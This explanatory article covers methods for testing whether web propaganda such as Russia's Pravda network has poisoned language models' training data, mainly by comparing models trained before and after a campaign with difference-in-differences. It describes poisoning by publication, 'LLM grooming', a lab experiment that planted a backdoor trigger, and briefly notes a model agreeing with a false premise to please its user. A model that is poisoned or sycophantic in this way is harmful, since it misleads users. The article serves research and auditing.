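# Comparing AI models trained before and after a manipulation campaign to test for data poisoning

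## Why compare models trained before and after a campaign?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of existing text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so propagandists and hoaxers can put their claims where developers collect text and hope that future models will repeat them. One way to test whether this has worked is to compare models trained before and after the campaign. Only a model whose training data extends past the start of the campaign could have learned from it. If that model repeats the campaign's claims more often than an earlier model does when asked the same questions, the campaign is a possible cause.

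### How web text reaches an answer

A web page passes through several steps before a model learns from it, and it can drop out at any of them. The first is a crawl, in which an automated program visits pages, follows their links and stores what it finds. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the archive's regular releases contain roughly two billion items each. A crawl can miss a site's text because of how the site is built. Glassbridge is a set of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media under other names. Many of its websites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. DFRLab spot-checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in them.

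The developer then removes duplicates, spam and pages with low quality scores from the crawl. Meta, for instance, does its own deduplication and scoring, so a page's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that any Meta model trained on it. If a campaign copies the same article onto dozens of sites, deduplication may leave one copy or none.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the real continuation more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training uses example answers, ratings or rewards to turn it into a useful assistant. Post-training can also mask what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a base model may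 complete a propaganda article from its opening sentence, while the assistant built on it corrects the article's claim.

False claims can also enter a chatbot's answers through web search. When a user asks a question, the chatbot fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, without changing the weights. A model whose training ended a year earlier can therefore repeat a false claim within hours of its publication. A developer can block a domain from search results, although new domains may soon replace it. Nobody can simply delete an article from a trained model, however. DFRLab considers full retraining the only cure for text that has reached the weights, which is probably too strong, since further post-training can change how a model answers.

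Only the training route depends on the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The cutoff usually comes months before the release date, because the developer has to train and test the model in between. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but the model's training data ends in December 2023. Anyone who used the release date as the cutoff would wrongly assume that the training data included another half a year of web text.

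### Poisoning by publication

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. In the classical form, an attacker gains access to a dataset that a developer has assembled and alters or adds records. Poisoning by publication requires no such access, because the publisher puts text on the open web for crawlers to collect. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) makes much the same distinction between corrupting a dataset that a developer curates and flooding the public sources that datasets are drawn from.

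Despite this convenience, the publisher cannot control whether a crawler takes his pages, how many copies survive the filter, or which model will train on them and when. This matters when interpreting laboratory results on poisoning. DFRLab cites an experiment, published in October 2025, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. But the researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, put the documents into the training data themselves. They were also planting a hidden trigger that made the model produce gibberish, rather than a belief about the war in Ukraine. Unlike tampering, though, publication leaves a dated public record, and a before-and-after test needs those dates.

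### The Pravda network

The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. It is unrelated to the Russian newspapers of that name. The network became publicly known through VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), published on 12 February by the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference. Part two, published within days, traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

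Sources disagree about when the network started. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives April 2022. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, gives "early 2022" in one place and February 2023 in another. Separating the groups of sites resolves most of the disagreement. VIGINUM lists 193 sites in three groups with their registration dates, and DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, covers the later growth.

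| Start | Sites | Audience or language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2013 | 147 "historical" sites named after towns and regions | Russian and Ukrainian localities | VIGINUM |
| April to December 2022 | 41 "-news.ru" sites | Russian speakers in Ukraine | VIGINUM |
| June 2023 | Five "pravda" sites | German, French, Polish, Spanish, English | VIGINUM |
| First half of 2024 | New domains for almost every EU country | National languages; Russian for the Baltic states and Moldova | DFRLab |
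| December 2024 to January 2025 | 28 new subdomains of news-pravda.com | Among others Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh | DFRLab |

The first "-news.ru" sites, which NewsGuard includes in its total of 150, date from April 2022. The German domain, pravda-de.com, was registered in February 2023 but published its first article on 23 June 2023, and the other four "pravda" domains date from the following day. DFRLab dates the first sites with "Pravda" in their names to 2022, but the registration dates do not support this. Its date may come from an older site for the Donetsk region, which it describes as reappearing in 2022 with the later Pravda design. The campaign starts in late June 2023 for questions in English, German, French, Spanish or Polish, and about a year and a half later for Welsh or Basque, so a study that covers several languages needs a start date for each.

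The network's size is also uncertain, because the usual figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 is an estimate from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published in a 48-hour window between 21 January and 4 February 2025, and scaled the average of 213.4 articles up to the whole network and a full year. The Serbian-language site alone supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different draw of ten could easily have given a very different total. The project thought its estimate was too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard then reported the yearly rate as the network's output in 2024, and other accounts repeated it.

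By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) listed 15,046,455 articles in 47 languages, going back to June 2023. The English-language hub is the largest site, with 2.4 million articles, followed by the Spanish, French, German and US editions with between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. Of the total, 6.8 million articles date from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3.0 million up to the end of 2024. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates, so this count is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure of 3.6 million, but that figure looks more like the pace of early 2025 than the total for 2024. A model whose training data ends in December 2024 could have been trained on at most about a fifth of the collection.

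The American Sunlight Project also coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for the mass placement of content with the intent that language models will reproduce a certain narrative. It inferred that intent from the sites, which have no search function, poor layouts and hardly any readers. Half of the 67 Telegram channels it found had eight subscribers or fewer. This suggests that the content is meant for language models, but the project names two other possible motives, which do not exclude the first. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia pick the material up, or to exploit the fact that people tend to believe what they have seen several times. The search engine optimisation that VIGINUM observed would serve all three motives. There is firmer evidence of intent for a different Russian operator, the Social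 Design Agency. Zaikova's *Bloomberg*, which summarises that news agency's reporting for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, describes internal documents with plans for encyclopedia-like sites to promote Russian narratives in search engines and language models.

The term has since become less precise. Danet uses it narrowly for training data and broadly to include web search and malicious prompts. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* mentions training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard sentence about "retrieved data", which suggests search. Comparing models trained before and after a campaign tests only for manipulation through training data.

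### Other explanations for a false answer

If a chatbot repeats a claim spread by the Pravda sites, training on those sites is one possible cause, but the answer alone is not enough to confirm it.

The chatbot may have found the claim by searching. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February of that year, which was far too recent to have gone through crawling, filtering and months of training. Search is especially likely to return propaganda when mainstream outlets have not covered a topic, because the propagandists' pages are then the only ones available. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, examines this problem in two recent models.

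The model may also have learned the claim in training, but from another source. This is a serious difficulty with the Pravda network, which only copies material from elsewhere. One of its themes is the false story that the US had secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a January 2023 article on this subject by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. The article appeared five months before the first "pravda" site. A chatbot built on that model could repeat the story fluently even with no Pravda pages in its training data.

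The wording of the question can also cause the error. One of NewsGuard's prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", assumes a ban that never happened, and a model that tends to agree with its user may give a reason for the ban without having read anything about it. An audit of one model at one moment has no baseline for separating these causes.

### The comparison as a natural experiment

The cleanest way to get a baseline would be to train two models that are identical except that one's training data includes the campaign's text. At the scale of commercial models, this costs too much for almost anyone outside the companies that build them, and outsiders do not have the data. Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside their control expose one group to an influence and leave a similar group unexposed, and compare the two. The textbook case is John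 Snow's study of cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to the same districts, but one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, so Snow compared the deaths among their customers.

Researchers can use training cutoffs to sort language models into those trained before a campaign and those trained after it began. The researcher chooses a campaign with a known start and two models, preferably successive versions from one developer. The before model's data ends before the campaign starts, and the after model's data runs well past that start. For the Pravda network in German, for example, the before model's data might end in spring 2023 and the after model's might run into 2026. With web search off, the researcher asks both models the same questions about claims the campaign spread, repeating each question several times because answers vary between runs. The researcher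 then counts how often each model repeats a claim as true. If the before model does so in 20 of 200 answers and the after model in 34 of 200, the rate has risen from 10% to 17%.

Those seven percentage points measure the campaign's effect only if nothing else that affects the answers has changed, and this condition can fail in three main ways. First, the dates may be wrong, because a model's knowledge of a source can end at a different date from the cutoff its developer states, and a campaign's text can take a long time to reach training data. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024. Second, the two versions may differ for reasons unrelated to the campaign, such as new post-training or other changes in what the web contains. Third, if either chatbot can still search the web, its answers may reflect what is online on the day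 of the test rather than what the model learned.

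## What exactly does the comparison estimate?

A before-and-after test should measure how much a campaign changed a model's answers. This effect is the rate at which the model trained after the campaign repeats its claims, minus the rate at which the same model would have repeated them if its training data had not included the campaign's text. A researcher can observe the first rate by asking the model questions, but nobody can observe the second because the model without that text does not exist. Statisticians call this missing outcome a counterfactual, and every design substitutes something observable for it.

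The definition leaves open what to remove and how to treat the order of the training data. The comparison could remove only the pages that the campaign published, or also what other people wrote because of the campaign, such as forum posts that repeat its claims and newspaper articles that debunk them. Order matters because, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, models are influenced more by data they meet later in training. Reshuffling the data and retraining therefore estimates a different effect from holding one training run fixed. Researchers need to hold a particular chatbot's own run fixed to find out whether the Pravda network changed it, but should average over many possible orders to find out whether such networks can change chatbots in general.

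In a recent experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*) came close to observing the missing model. They repeated the last stage of training before post-training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the data and its order the same, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens (words or parts of words) with their own documents. The institute's original model then showed what the new one would have been like without those documents. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model. They also cannot edit its training data, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025, *Rewriting History*) did with open models. They cannot even count which words occur together in that data, which the statistical alternative to retraining in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*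 (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) requires.

### From one difference to two

The before model is the simplest stand-in for the missing model, but using it attributes the whole rise to the campaign, when other changes between versions could have caused some of it. For example, a newer version that is more inclined to agree with its users will probably repeat more false claims of every kind, with or without the campaign.

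Difference-in-differences, a method that economists often use to evaluate policies, tries to remove such general changes. The researcher also asks both models about comparison narratives, which are similar false claims that the campaign did not spread. If these rise too, something other than the campaign is probably responsible, and the researcher subtracts their rise:

effect = (seeded after − seeded before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

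The following figures are invented:

| | Before model | After model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded narratives | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
| Comparison narratives | 6% | 11% | +5 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +1 point |

Repetition rose by three quarters in the first row, but that row alone doesn't show how much of the rise the campaign caused. Repetition of the comparison narratives rose by five points without a campaign. If the seeded narratives would have done the same, they would have reached 13% anyway, and the campaign added only the remaining point. Even that point could be due to chance unless the study is very large.

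Comparing models from different companies cannot replace this second difference. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that a model's cutoff is almost perfectly collinear with the model itself across providers, so a researcher cannot separate the effect of the cutoff from other differences between the models. That study examined the scores that language models give to company earnings calls. It measured how scoring by DeepSeek and Qwen, whose cutoffs fell within 2024, changed for calls after the cutoff, then subtracted the change over the same months in five models that had no cutoff in that period. Its comparison group was therefore other models rather than other narratives. The results were evidence against a cutoff effect.

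### Parallel trends

Subtracting five points is correct only if the seeded narratives would also have risen by five points without the campaign. This is the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two groups can start at different levels, so the assumption can hold even if the campaign picked claims that were already popular. But it may fail if the campaign picked claims that were about to become popular anyway. Suppose the campaign took up a rumour about corruption in Ukraine just as ordinary newspapers began to report on a real corruption case. The after model would have been trained on much more text about the subject from other sources, and might repeat the rumour more often even without the campaign.

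The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the example, the comparison narratives rose by five points, which is growth by a factor of 11/6. If the seeded narratives would have grown by the same factor without the campaign, they would have reached 8% × 11/6 = 14.7%. The estimate then changes from +1 point to −0.7 points, and the campaign appears to have slightly reduced repetition. The four rates in the table are not enough to determine which calculation is right.

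Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds on every scale only under restrictive conditions, such as when chance decided which group received the treatment or when neither group would have changed without it. Their exception for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model repeats a claim, doesn't settle the choice between points and proportions, because it concerns the numbers assigned to individual answers and that choice concerns the rates of whole groups. A practical remedy is to choose comparison narratives that the before model repeats about as often as the seeded ones, because the two calculations agree when the starting rates are equal.

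### No anticipation

The before model must also be free of the campaign's influence. Roth and colleagues call this assumption, known as no anticipation, "often hidden". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that researchers usually take it to mean that people did not change their behaviour when they learned that a policy was coming. Read literally, the assumption is trivial, since a cause cannot come after its effect.

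A language model cannot react to an announcement, but if a researcher gets the dates wrong, the before model's training data may already include some of the campaign's text. The starting rate then includes part of the effect. Suppose early articles had raised the before model's repetition of the seeded narratives from 5% to 8%. The estimate of one point would then leave out three points of the campaign's effect.

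The Pravda network makes this harder because it copies material that can be older than its sites, such as the RT article on biological laboratories. If the study is about the Pravda network, that article belongs in the baseline, and the comparison measures what the copying added. If the study is about Russian state propaganda as a whole, the "before" model has already been exposed to it, and the estimate will be too low. The researcher has to decide which one to study before choosing the models.

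With several models trained before the campaign, a researcher can check whether the seeded and comparison narratives moved together before it began, although such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a problem. A gap is also hard to interpret because, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows, it may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both. For a propaganda campaign, anticipation would mean that the text reached training data earlier than the researcher thought, and non-parallel trends would mean that the claims were already spreading on their own.

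### Spillover onto the comparison narratives

A campaign may affect more than the claims it spreads. Thousands of articles hostile to Ukraine could change how a model writes about Ukraine and make it more likely to accept other false claims on the subject. The comparison narratives then rise partly because of the campaign, and the researcher subtracts part of the effect he wants to measure. Suppose the campaign caused two of the five points by which the comparison narratives rose in the example. Without it, they would have risen by three points and the seeded narratives would have reached 11%. The true effect would then be three points instead of the one point the comparison gives.

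*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, if a campaign provoked many fact-checks that made the model more sceptical of false claims in general, the campaign would look more effective than it was.

Spillover can be larger than the effect under study. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, and the retrained model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. On average, it gave each token in those unseen papers a probability about 4% higher than the original model did. The inserted papers gained only about 2% more than matched papers that the experimenters had left out. Banaei and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had trained on a specific document, and subtracting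 the gain of the unseen papers is correct for that question. Someone who wants to measure the total influence of the inserted text would lose roughly two thirds of the gain by subtracting it. Predicting scientific papers is very different from repeating propaganda, so these proportions may not hold for a manipulation campaign.

Comparison narratives on distant subjects are less affected by spillover but also less likely to follow the same trend as the targeted narrative. Economists face the same trade-off. Butts discusses two studies of a US programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. The first compared these neighbourhoods with others, typically far away, whose applications the government had rejected, and found significant reductions in poverty. The second compared them with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect, possibly because those areas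 benefited too.

Butts proposes sorting the comparison areas into rings by distance and estimating the spillover in each. A study of the Pravda network could similarly group comparison claims by how close their topics are to those of the claims being tested: other false claims about Ukraine, false claims about other parts of Russian foreign policy, and health hoaxes. A rise concentrated in the claims about Ukraine would suggest spillover, although ordinary news about the war could produce the same pattern.

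### The problem of new claims

The before model's answers are a useful baseline only if it could have repeated the claim. If the claim is a false story about an election held in 2025, a model whose training data ends in 2023 has no information about the election and will usually answer that it has none. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's training data ends, reports this pattern in xAI's Grok-4, whose refusals rose sharply at the same point in time where its answers about events became less accurate.

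If the before model repeats the story in 0% of its answers and the after model in 12%, the rise is little evidence of the campaign's effect. The after model has learned that the election took place and perhaps also the false story, which it may have picked up from articles that debunked it. Including the claim in the question does not help, because the before model may accept the false premise.

Using comparison narratives that are as new as the seeded ones does not solve the problem. If the before model repeats neither kind of claim, both starting rates are zero, and the formula reduces to the after model's seeded rate minus its comparison rate. The before model then contributes nothing, and the researcher must assume that, without the campaign, the after model would have repeated both sets of claims equally often. This is a much stronger assumption than parallel trends, because some false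 stories are more plausible or more widely reported than others.

A usable baseline therefore requires claims about older subjects, such as the story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which could already appear in the training data of a model trained up to spring 2023. General attitudes can also serve as a baseline, such as how much responsibility for the war a model assigns to Russia, because the before model's answers already show a measurable attitude. But ordinary news can also easily shift attitudes, and it is hard to find a comparison attitude that the campaign did not affect. Since much propaganda concerns current events, the design can test only part of what a campaign publishes.

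### The design inside a single training run

Difference-in-differences is most convincing when the treatment is assigned at random and the researcher knows exactly when it happens. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies the method within the training of individual models, which met both conditions. The paper estimates counterfactual memorisation, which is how much better a model predicts a piece of text after training on it than it would have without that training.

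They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data in the order in which the models processed it, along with checkpoints saved during training. Lesci and colleagues sampled about 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 from a validation set, which the models never trained on. They then measured how probable each passage was according to 96 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart. For text that the model trained on at a given step, the estimate is:

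effect = (trained text, later checkpoint − trained text, last checkpoint before that step) − (validation text, later checkpoint − validation text, last checkpoint before that step)

The trained text corresponds to the seeded narratives and the validation text to the comparison narratives. A model improves at predicting English during training whether or not it has been trained on a given passage, and its performance on the validation text measures this general improvement. The parallel-trends assumption is plausible because the developers shuffled the data, so the passages at one step should resemble those at any other. The no-anticipation assumption is plausible because the order of training is on record. The researchers also chose the models trained on deduplicated data, which makes it less likely that a model had been trained on a copy of a passage earlier.

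With data shuffled in this way, one could simply compare trained and validation text at the later checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues show that also subtracting the scores from the earlier checkpoint can still make the estimate more precise, because a passage that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. This helps when the correlation between passages' scores at the two checkpoints is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives a fifth of the variance of the simpler comparison. But in an audit of two chatbot versions whose answers are only loosely related, subtracting the earlier scores would make the estimate noisier.

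Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern over training was similar across sizes, so the pattern in a model with 410 million parameters could predict that in one with 12 billion. An after model that is much larger than the before model may therefore respond more strongly to the same campaign. A null result in a small open model is also weak evidence about a large commercial one.

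The choice of measure also affected the results. The researchers mostly missed the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model when they counted only whether its most probable next token was correct, but finer measures detected it. Counting how often a chatbot repeats a claim is similarly coarse. A campaign could make a false answer more probable without making it common enough to appear in a few hundred replies. But a model can memorise an article without presenting its claims as true, so the Pythia results do not show how often a chatbot would do so.

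### Text that comes early or late in training

The immediate effect of a passage followed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the weights. Pythia's learning rate is high early in training and then declines, and the models at first memorised early text more strongly but then forgot much of it. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer statistically significant, and the last batches had the strongest remaining effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early adjustments overwrite what the models learned before, while the small adjustments near the end preserve it. Pythia's developers had found no influence of order. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

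An experiment in *Hubble* supports the later finding. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted text at different phases of training in six one-billion-parameter models and found that models can forget text that does not appear again.

The recency effect does not always appear, though. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted early and late left almost equal traces. The early ones had about four times the initial effect, but only 21% of it survived, compared with 82% for the late ones. These differences cancelled out because of how that training stage lowered the learning rate, and a different schedule could favour early or late documents.

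"Early" and "late" refer here to positions in the training run, which need not match the order of publication. Developers commonly shuffle pretraining text, so a model may process an article from 2022 after one from 2024. A campaign that places a single article therefore has little control over the result. If the model processes the article early, the trace may be gone by the time anyone tests the finished model, and the test will find nothing even though the text was in the training data. A network that publishes the same claims for years is more likely to leave a trace, because shuffling scatters its articles across the whole run and some will come near the end. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the effect also grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. Deduplication reduces this advantage, and so does a larger corpus, since Wei and colleagues found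 that models memorise the same text less well when it makes up a smaller share of the training data.

Two models trained after the campaign could therefore respond differently to the same articles just because they were trained on them in a different order. A null result for one model does not show that the campaign failed to affect the other.

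## Where has comparison across cutoffs worked?

Researchers have mostly used training cutoffs to study benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for measuring what a model can do. Benchmark questions often circulate on the web with their solutions, so a model trained on them can score well from memory. This problem, known as contamination, works much like poisoning by publication, except that nobody intends it. It is also easier to measure, because a model's answer to a coding question either passes its tests or fails them.

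These studies take two forms. Some test one model on many dated items from before and after its cutoff. Because the model is the same, a difference in its results cannot come from new post-training or a larger model, but the newer items may be harder. Other studies test one item on many models, which keeps the difficulty constant, but the models can differ in any way. A before-and-after test of propaganda combines the two by testing many claims on at least two models.

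### One model, many dated problems

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up an informal test from March 2023. In that test, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, but none of ten recent easy problems. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the model's training cutoff, so GPT-4 might have memorized solutions to the older problems.

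The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the same stated cutoff, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. The models wrote programs, which the researchers ran on Codeforces' own test cases, sometimes more than 500 for one problem. The researchers also used 765 problems from before the cutoff and 72 from after it from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. The models had to give these answers directly.

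A lower pass rate on newer problems would have been weak evidence on its own, because the problems had changed. For example, the median input in the public Codeforces test cases was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough guide to how many copies of the problem and its solution a model could have trained on.

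They then estimated how the pass rate depended on dose and on the website's own difficulty rating, separately for older and newer problems:

log(odds of passing a test) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub presence)

The odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. The odds ratio, *e*^*c*, is the factor by which the odds change when the logarithm of GitHub presence rises by one. An odds ratio of 1 means that GitHub presence makes no difference.

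If the models memorized solutions, they should score higher on problems that appear more often on GitHub, but only for problems published before the cutoff. If popular problems are easier for some other reason, the models should also score higher on the popular ones published after the cutoff. The later problems therefore serve as a control for that possibility, much as comparison narratives serve as controls in difference-in-differences.

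| Website and model | Odds ratio before cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 (1.131 to 1.949) | No problem solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.277 (0.961 to 1.716) | No problem solved |

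GPT-4's results on Codeforces fit the prediction closely. The relationship with GitHub presence disappears at the cutoff, and the interval for the newer problems rules out an effect as large as the one for older problems. The same pattern appeared with only the public test cases, and with only those revealed after a competition. But the effect is small. With natural logarithms, a problem mentioned 100 times as often had about 22% higher odds of a pass, which would raise a pass rate of 20% to about 23%. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the regression treats the tests of one problem as independent, although a program that passes one test often passes the others.

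The remaining results are weaker. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on Codeforces, the two intervals overlap, and the difference calculated from the published figures is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have had more training on problems from after its cutoff than GPT-4 did. On Project Euler, its odds ratio was not statistically significant even before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the 72 newer puzzles, so the effect of GitHub presence cannot be estimated for them. The models might have failed because they had memorised the old answers, or because the new puzzles were much harder.

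The researchers also gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title. GitHub presence made no difference to the answers on either side of the cutoff. This does not fit simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised widely copied pages should have known the titles too. When they asked for the descriptive tags that Codeforces attaches to its problems, greater GitHub presence went with worse answers. Roberts and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely copy the tags along with the problem, but that does not explain the result for titles.

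The paper also notes that an unmeasured factor could affect both how widely a problem spread and how well the models solved it. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after the cutoff. Such leakage would make the newer problems a less clean comparison and the contrast with older ones smaller than it should be.

### The same tasks in four programming languages

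Another way to deal with changing difficulty is to compare the same tasks in several programming languages. In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 721 tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The models wrote in Java, a very common language, and in Scala, OCaml and Haskell, which are associated with functional programming, a style that builds programs from mathematical functions. To look for contamination, the researchers sorted the tasks into six periods by release date and compared GPT-4o's results on tasks released before and after its cutoff.

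GPT-4o's pass rate in Java was 52.0% on tasks from before its training cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, the rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell it stayed low and stable. Lang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had trained on solutions to the older Java and Scala tasks, and that its training data contained little OCaml or Haskell.

The languages with flat results look like a good comparison group. If LeetCode's tasks had simply become harder, GPT-4o should have done worse in all four languages. LeetCode provides no starter code for OCaml or Haskell, so people have probably published far fewer solutions in them. In that respect, the two languages are similar to claims that a campaign did not spread.

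But the comparison has weaknesses. A solution memorised in Java can help a model write the same algorithm in OCaml, just as propaganda about one claim can affect answers about a related one. If that happened, OCaml results should have fallen too, though by less. The programs also failed for different reasons in different languages. About 21% of GPT-4o's OCaml and Haskell programs did not compile, so they could not run, compared with 6% in Java and 10% in Scala. A model that often gets a language's grammar wrong may gain little from remembering how to solve the task. The pass rate would then stay flat even if the tasks had become harder and the model remembered the old ones.

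GPT-4o solved 38.8% of all the Scala tasks, which is higher than both the "before" and the "after" rate. Those two rates therefore cannot be averages over all older and all newer tasks, and may come from single periods. In OCaml it solved 36.2% of all tasks. If that rate was stable over time, GPT-4o was much better at OCaml than at Scala on new tasks, which is hard to explain by a lack of OCaml in its training data. Lang and colleagues chart the pass rates by period for all four languages but state the change in numbers only for Java and Scala, so a reader could only roughly estimate a difference-in-differences from the chart. Their comparison makes contamination more plausible than the drop in Java alone would, but it cannot show how much of the drop contamination caused.

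### Results without the expected drop

Other comparisons across a cutoff found no clear difference. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had models read an academic paper and reconstruct its causal diagram, a drawing of which factors influence which others. Their benchmark, ReCITE, contains 292 papers, 35 of which appeared in 2024 or later. They compared three models' F1 scores on papers from before and after each model's cutoff. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of a model's diagram is valid with how much of the original it recovers.

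| Model | Stated cutoff | F1 before cutoff | F1 after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.288 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | 0.388 | 0.342 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and two of the three go in the opposite direction from what memorisation would produce. Saklad and colleagues conclude that training on these papers did not affect performance, but the results don't establish this, because the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect of memorisation. With 35 newer papers and scores that vary this much, the margin of error for Llama is about ±0.06, or a fifth of its average score. The other two models have later cutoffs, so they have at most 35 newer papers and probably fewer.

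The task also depends little on memory. The model is given the paper's text, and the correct answer is a diagram, which a text crawler would usually miss. An audit of propaganda can have the same problem. If a question quotes an article at length and asks the model to explain it, the answer will depend mostly on the quotation, so the before and after models may respond alike even if only one trained on the campaign's text.

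Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested whether models can predict future research. For each of 52 machine learning topics, a model received the papers published up to a given month, or a summary of them, and proposed five ideas. A second model then judged whether papers from the following months matched any of those ideas. This is only a forecast if the first model has not trained on the later papers, so the researchers checked one of the models they tested, GPT-4.1, for contamination by comparing periods whose later papers it might have trained on with periods after its stated knowledge cutoff.

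At least one of the five ideas matched a later paper in 74.4% of the possibly contaminated cases and in 72.8% of the others, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). Li and colleagues reject using 8.5 points as an upper limit on the effect of contamination. The two groups of periods also differed in how many earlier papers the model could draw on, how many later papers its ideas could match, and perhaps how predictable the topics were.

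The interval covers only chance variation between cases, not such differences. Suppose memory raised the rate by eight points in the earlier periods, but the later periods had more papers to match, which raised their rate by six. The observed difference would be two points, and collecting more cases would only narrow the interval around that wrong answer. Li and colleagues add that a model's stated knowledge boundary does not show which documents it was trained on, and that a result for GPT-4.1 does not rule out memory effects in the other models they studied.

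Their measure also makes a difference harder to find. In a sample of forecasts from several models, the vaguest ideas matched a later paper in 41% of cases and the most specific in 21%, so a model can score well with vague ideas without knowing anything about the later papers. The judging model's matches are also uncertain. In a blind check of an earlier version of the experiment, human annotators accepted fewer than half of an automated judge's matches and often disagreed with each other. Vague claims and an unreliable judge would also make differences harder to find in an audit of propaganda.

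### One phrase, many models

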